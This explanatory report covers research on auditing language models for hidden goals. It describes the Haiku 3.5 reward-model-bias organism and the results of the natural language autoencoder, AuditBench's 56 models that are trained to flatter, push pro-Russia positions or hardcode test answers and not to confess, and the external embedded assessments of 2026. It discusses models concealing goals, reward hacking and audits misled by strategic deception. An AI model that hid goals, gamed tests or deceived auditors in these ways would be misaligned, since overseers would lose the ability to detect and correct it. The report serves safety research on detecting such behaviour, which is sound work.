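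An audit succeeded only if its report showed that the organism knew its behaviours exploited documented reward-model biases; a list of odd behaviours was not enough. According to Anthropic, agents with the natural language autoencoder but no training data succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time. Without the autoencoder, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

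In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to show a habit, such as adding chocolate, and then read descriptions of the activations throughout the answer. Some descriptions labelled the behaviour as a known reward-model bias, most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn. In separate tests on nine prompts, descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study.

| Audit of the Haiku 3.5 organism | Auditor | Access | Success |
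|---|---|---|---|
| Blind game, 2025 | Human teams | Training data | 3 of 3 teams |
| Blind game, 2025 | Human team | No training data | 0 of 1 team |
| First automated audit, 2025 | One agent | Chat, training data, interpretability tools | 13% |
| First automated audit, 2025 | Many agents, findings combined | The same | 42% |
| Second automated audit, 2026 | One agent | Natural language autoencoder, no training data | 12–15% |
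| Second automated audit, 2026 | One agent | Other tools, no training data | Under 3% |

The two automated audits used different auditors, software and grading, so their success rates of 13% and 12–15% are not comparable. In the 2026 audit, the natural language autoencoder raised the success rate at least fourfold, but more than five out of six investigations still failed. For a 95% chance of at least one success, an auditor would need 24 independent runs at a 12% success rate or 19 at 15%, compared with at least 99 without the autoencoder. At 12%, about three of the 24 reports would be correct, and the auditor would have to recognise which ones. Real runs by the same agent also tend to repeat the same mistakes, so each extra run would help less than an independent one.

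The grading rules favour the autoencoder. The researchers began with the rules from the first automated audit, which gave too little credit to reports that relied on evidence from inside the model, and added a clause to correct this. They adjusted the rules until the grader agreed with two of the researchers on 22 reports. The added clause was reasonable, since the experiment was about succeeding without the documents, but it makes success easier for the kind of report that the autoencoder helps to produce.

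The autoencoder's descriptions may also reflect information about the biases that was already in its weights. The part that writes the descriptions started as a copy of the organism, so its weights contained some knowledge of the planted documents, although its own training text contained none. When it described chocolate as a known reward-model bias, that information could have come from the activation, or the activation could have encoded only a chocolate recipe and the weights supplied the rest. Either would help an auditor find out what the organism had learned, but only the first would show that the organism was representing reward models as it wrote the recipe.

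The 2026 audit also confirmed that plain search works well. Agents that could search only the pretraining corpus, which contained the planted documents, often tried "reward model" or a similar query and found the Oxford study almost immediately. The autoencoder did not improve their results, and the researchers call it almost a distraction. Agents with all the training data did worse because they assumed that misalignment came from the later stages of training and searched there first, but the autoencoder did help them.

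### Finding the chocolate but not the reason

The SAE evidence in the agents' reports included features for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but no feature for reward-model bias itself. The natural language autoencoder mainly helped agents connect a behaviour they had already seen to the general concept. It didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found.

The specific habit was therefore easy to find, but the concept behind it was hard to find. Depth can't explain the difference, since both tools read the same layer. A dictionary can also capture the concept, since SAEs trained on the planted documents had features for it. The difference more likely comes from the training text. Ordinary text includes many chocolate recipes but very little about the biases of reward models, so a dictionary built from it will have the first concept but probably not the second.

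If this is right, goals will often be harder to find than habits at any layer. A habit involves something that appears in the model's output and is usually common in text, while the reason for the habit may never appear in the output and may be rare in the training data. This conclusion comes from one model organism with one goal, and testing it properly requires many organisms.

### Fifty-six more organisms

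Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with hidden behaviours from Llama 3.3 70B. Each model has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or writing code that passes tests by hardcoding the answers. The researchers used two methods to instil each behaviour and two to train the resulting models not to confess, giving 56 combinations.

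One method trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other used 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. The training against confession started from prompts that made a model confess, and a language model rewrote the answers to remove the confession. The milder version trained the model to imitate the rewritten answers. The stronger version, called KTO, also penalised the original confessions.

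Sheshadri and colleagues report that before this second step, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations confessed on about 9%. After KTO, the rates fell to about 2% and 1%.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could always chat with the target and had one additional tool in most conditions. It investigated each model 16 times per condition. It could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was correct. "Scaffolded" tools use a second language model to produce many varied prompts and return all the results at once. The table gives success rates over all 56 models.

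| Tool in addition to chat | Uses activations | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | No | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded sampling of user messages | No | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling (writing the start of the answer) | No | 51.6% |
| None | No | 35.5% |
| The same three methods without scaffolding | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

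The tools that read or change activations helped only on the easiest targets, which were models trained on documents and then given the milder training against confession. On these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations and given the same milder training, and they lowered the success rate on KTO models by 3 to 4 percentage points. Activation oracles and one kind of steering did best, while SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

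Sheshadri and colleagues read the SAE features and the logit lens at layer 50 of 80, and used layer 40 for activation oracles and steering. They tried only one layer per tool, so a different choice might have changed the ranking. They did not test a natural language autoencoder, which had given the best results on the Haiku organism without training data.

Sparse features were very useful for some behaviours. One organism expresses scepticism about AI regulation when the conversation turns to specific laws. Among the models trained on documents, with the milder training against confession, this behaviour was exposed in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 with SAE features, because the agent used features for AI governance and regulation to decide what to ask about. AI governance is fairly abstract, so a dictionary can cover abstract subjects when they come up often enough in ordinary text.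 But activation oracles succeeded in 14 of 16 runs, and two scaffolded tools that don't use activations succeeded in 15.

In other cases the agent had the right evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. For the organism that hardcodes test answers, SAE features pointed to the input and output formats of programming competitions. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code but didn't check whether the model was writing real solutions. It also misread evidence that didn't come from activations. Petri's summaries described a model that grows more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, and the agent took this for sycophancy. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, meaning that a tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent that uses it.

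The agent also lost time to misleading evidence, because steering a model towards honesty often produced false confessions of misalignment. In steering experiments generally, changing what a model writes about itself doesn't necessarily make it more truthful.

How easily a behaviour was detected depended on how often it appears as well as how abstract it is. Chat alone reliably exposed flattery and self-promotion, which show up in ordinary answers. It rarely exposed the model that gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and no activation-based tool helped. Scaffolded sampling of user messages, in which the model writes the user's side of the conversation, exposed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had been trained. The model wrote messages from invented users who worked at Anthropic, which showed the agent which condition to test.

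*AuditBench* sets an easier task than the Haiku game. The agent gets ten guesses to name a behaviour, whereas in the Haiku game, listing behaviours without identifying their common cause counts as a failure. An agent that could only chat still failed the *AuditBench* task almost two-thirds of the time.

### Are planted goals easier to find than natural ones?

A goal that researchers plant in a few thousand training steps may look different inside a model from one that develops over its whole training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Julian Minder and colleagues showing that narrow fine-tuning changes only a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. A goal that arose more diffusely would not be confined to such a small part, so success rates on planted goals would overstate how well auditing would detect it.

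Their own results support this concern, because success depended heavily on the training method. Averaged over all tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, but 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations with KTO. On this hardest group, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and the best tool beat chat alone by 2.1 percentage points. Scaffolded text completion, the best tool overall, got most of its lead from the models trained on documents, where it succeeded more than 80% of the time.

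The Haiku organism also learned its biases from synthetic documents. If such models are generally easier to audit, the 12–15% success rate may be higher than an auditor could expect with a goal that arose naturally. Anthropic made a similar point about the blind game, noting that in practice there may be no small set of documents that fully explains what is wrong with a model.

Planted goals can also be harder to find than natural flaws, because researchers train the model organisms to hide them. For example, the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered English prompts in Russian did not hide its flaw. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent audited three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company but not to hide the sabotage. The person identified all three and did not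 mistake either of two harmless models for a saboteur. The test was small, and overt sabotage is easier to notice than the hidden reason behind a model's preference for chocolate.

Natural goals might therefore be harder to find because they are diffuse, or easier because the model hasn't learned to hide them. Nobody knows which effect is larger, and it would be difficult to measure because with a natural goal there is no known answer to check an audit against. The first possibility is more worrying for an auditor. A model capable of strategic deception might have a diffuse goal and also conceal it.

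Varying the training methods, as *AuditBench* does, is the best available way to check whether an auditing tool might also work on a natural goal. A tool that works on every kind of organism is more likely to do so than one that works only on models trained on documents. So far, no tool has worked on every kind. Anthropic has also released an open-source replication of the reward-model organism, so outside researchers can test their tools on the same goal. Success on cooperative organisms would still not be enough, because *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* found that both black-box and activation-based audits could be misled into confident wrong answers.

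### Who audits models in late 2026

Developers carried out the audits of Claude described here, with full access to the model and its training data. Outside organisations have recently begun to work inside AI companies, though on more limited terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. METR's work at Anthropic covers much more than hidden goals. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

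In November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026). Between them, they will examine the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring. Two have a background in interpretability. Goodfire trained the sparse autoencoders that Sheshadri and colleagues used in *AuditBench*, and Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for understanding model behaviour.

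Apollo Research's assignment is the closest to a search for hidden goals. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment, their successors' alignment, or the controls on them. They will look at training, evaluations and use inside the company, and ask whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

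Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes a narrower task. Over six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will review how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. They will have access to raw chains of thought, transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and a handful of models, including at least one internal model. OpenAI pays for computing but not for the work, approves the staff and decides on requests for further access. It can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

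Transluce describes this as not comparable to employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said outside researchers would get that level of access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Transluce lists terms that allow it to run some of its own tools on the available models, but it doesn't mention access to activations. Without activations, assessors could still use the scaffolded prompting that did best in *AuditBench*, but not probes, sparse features or activation-to-text models.
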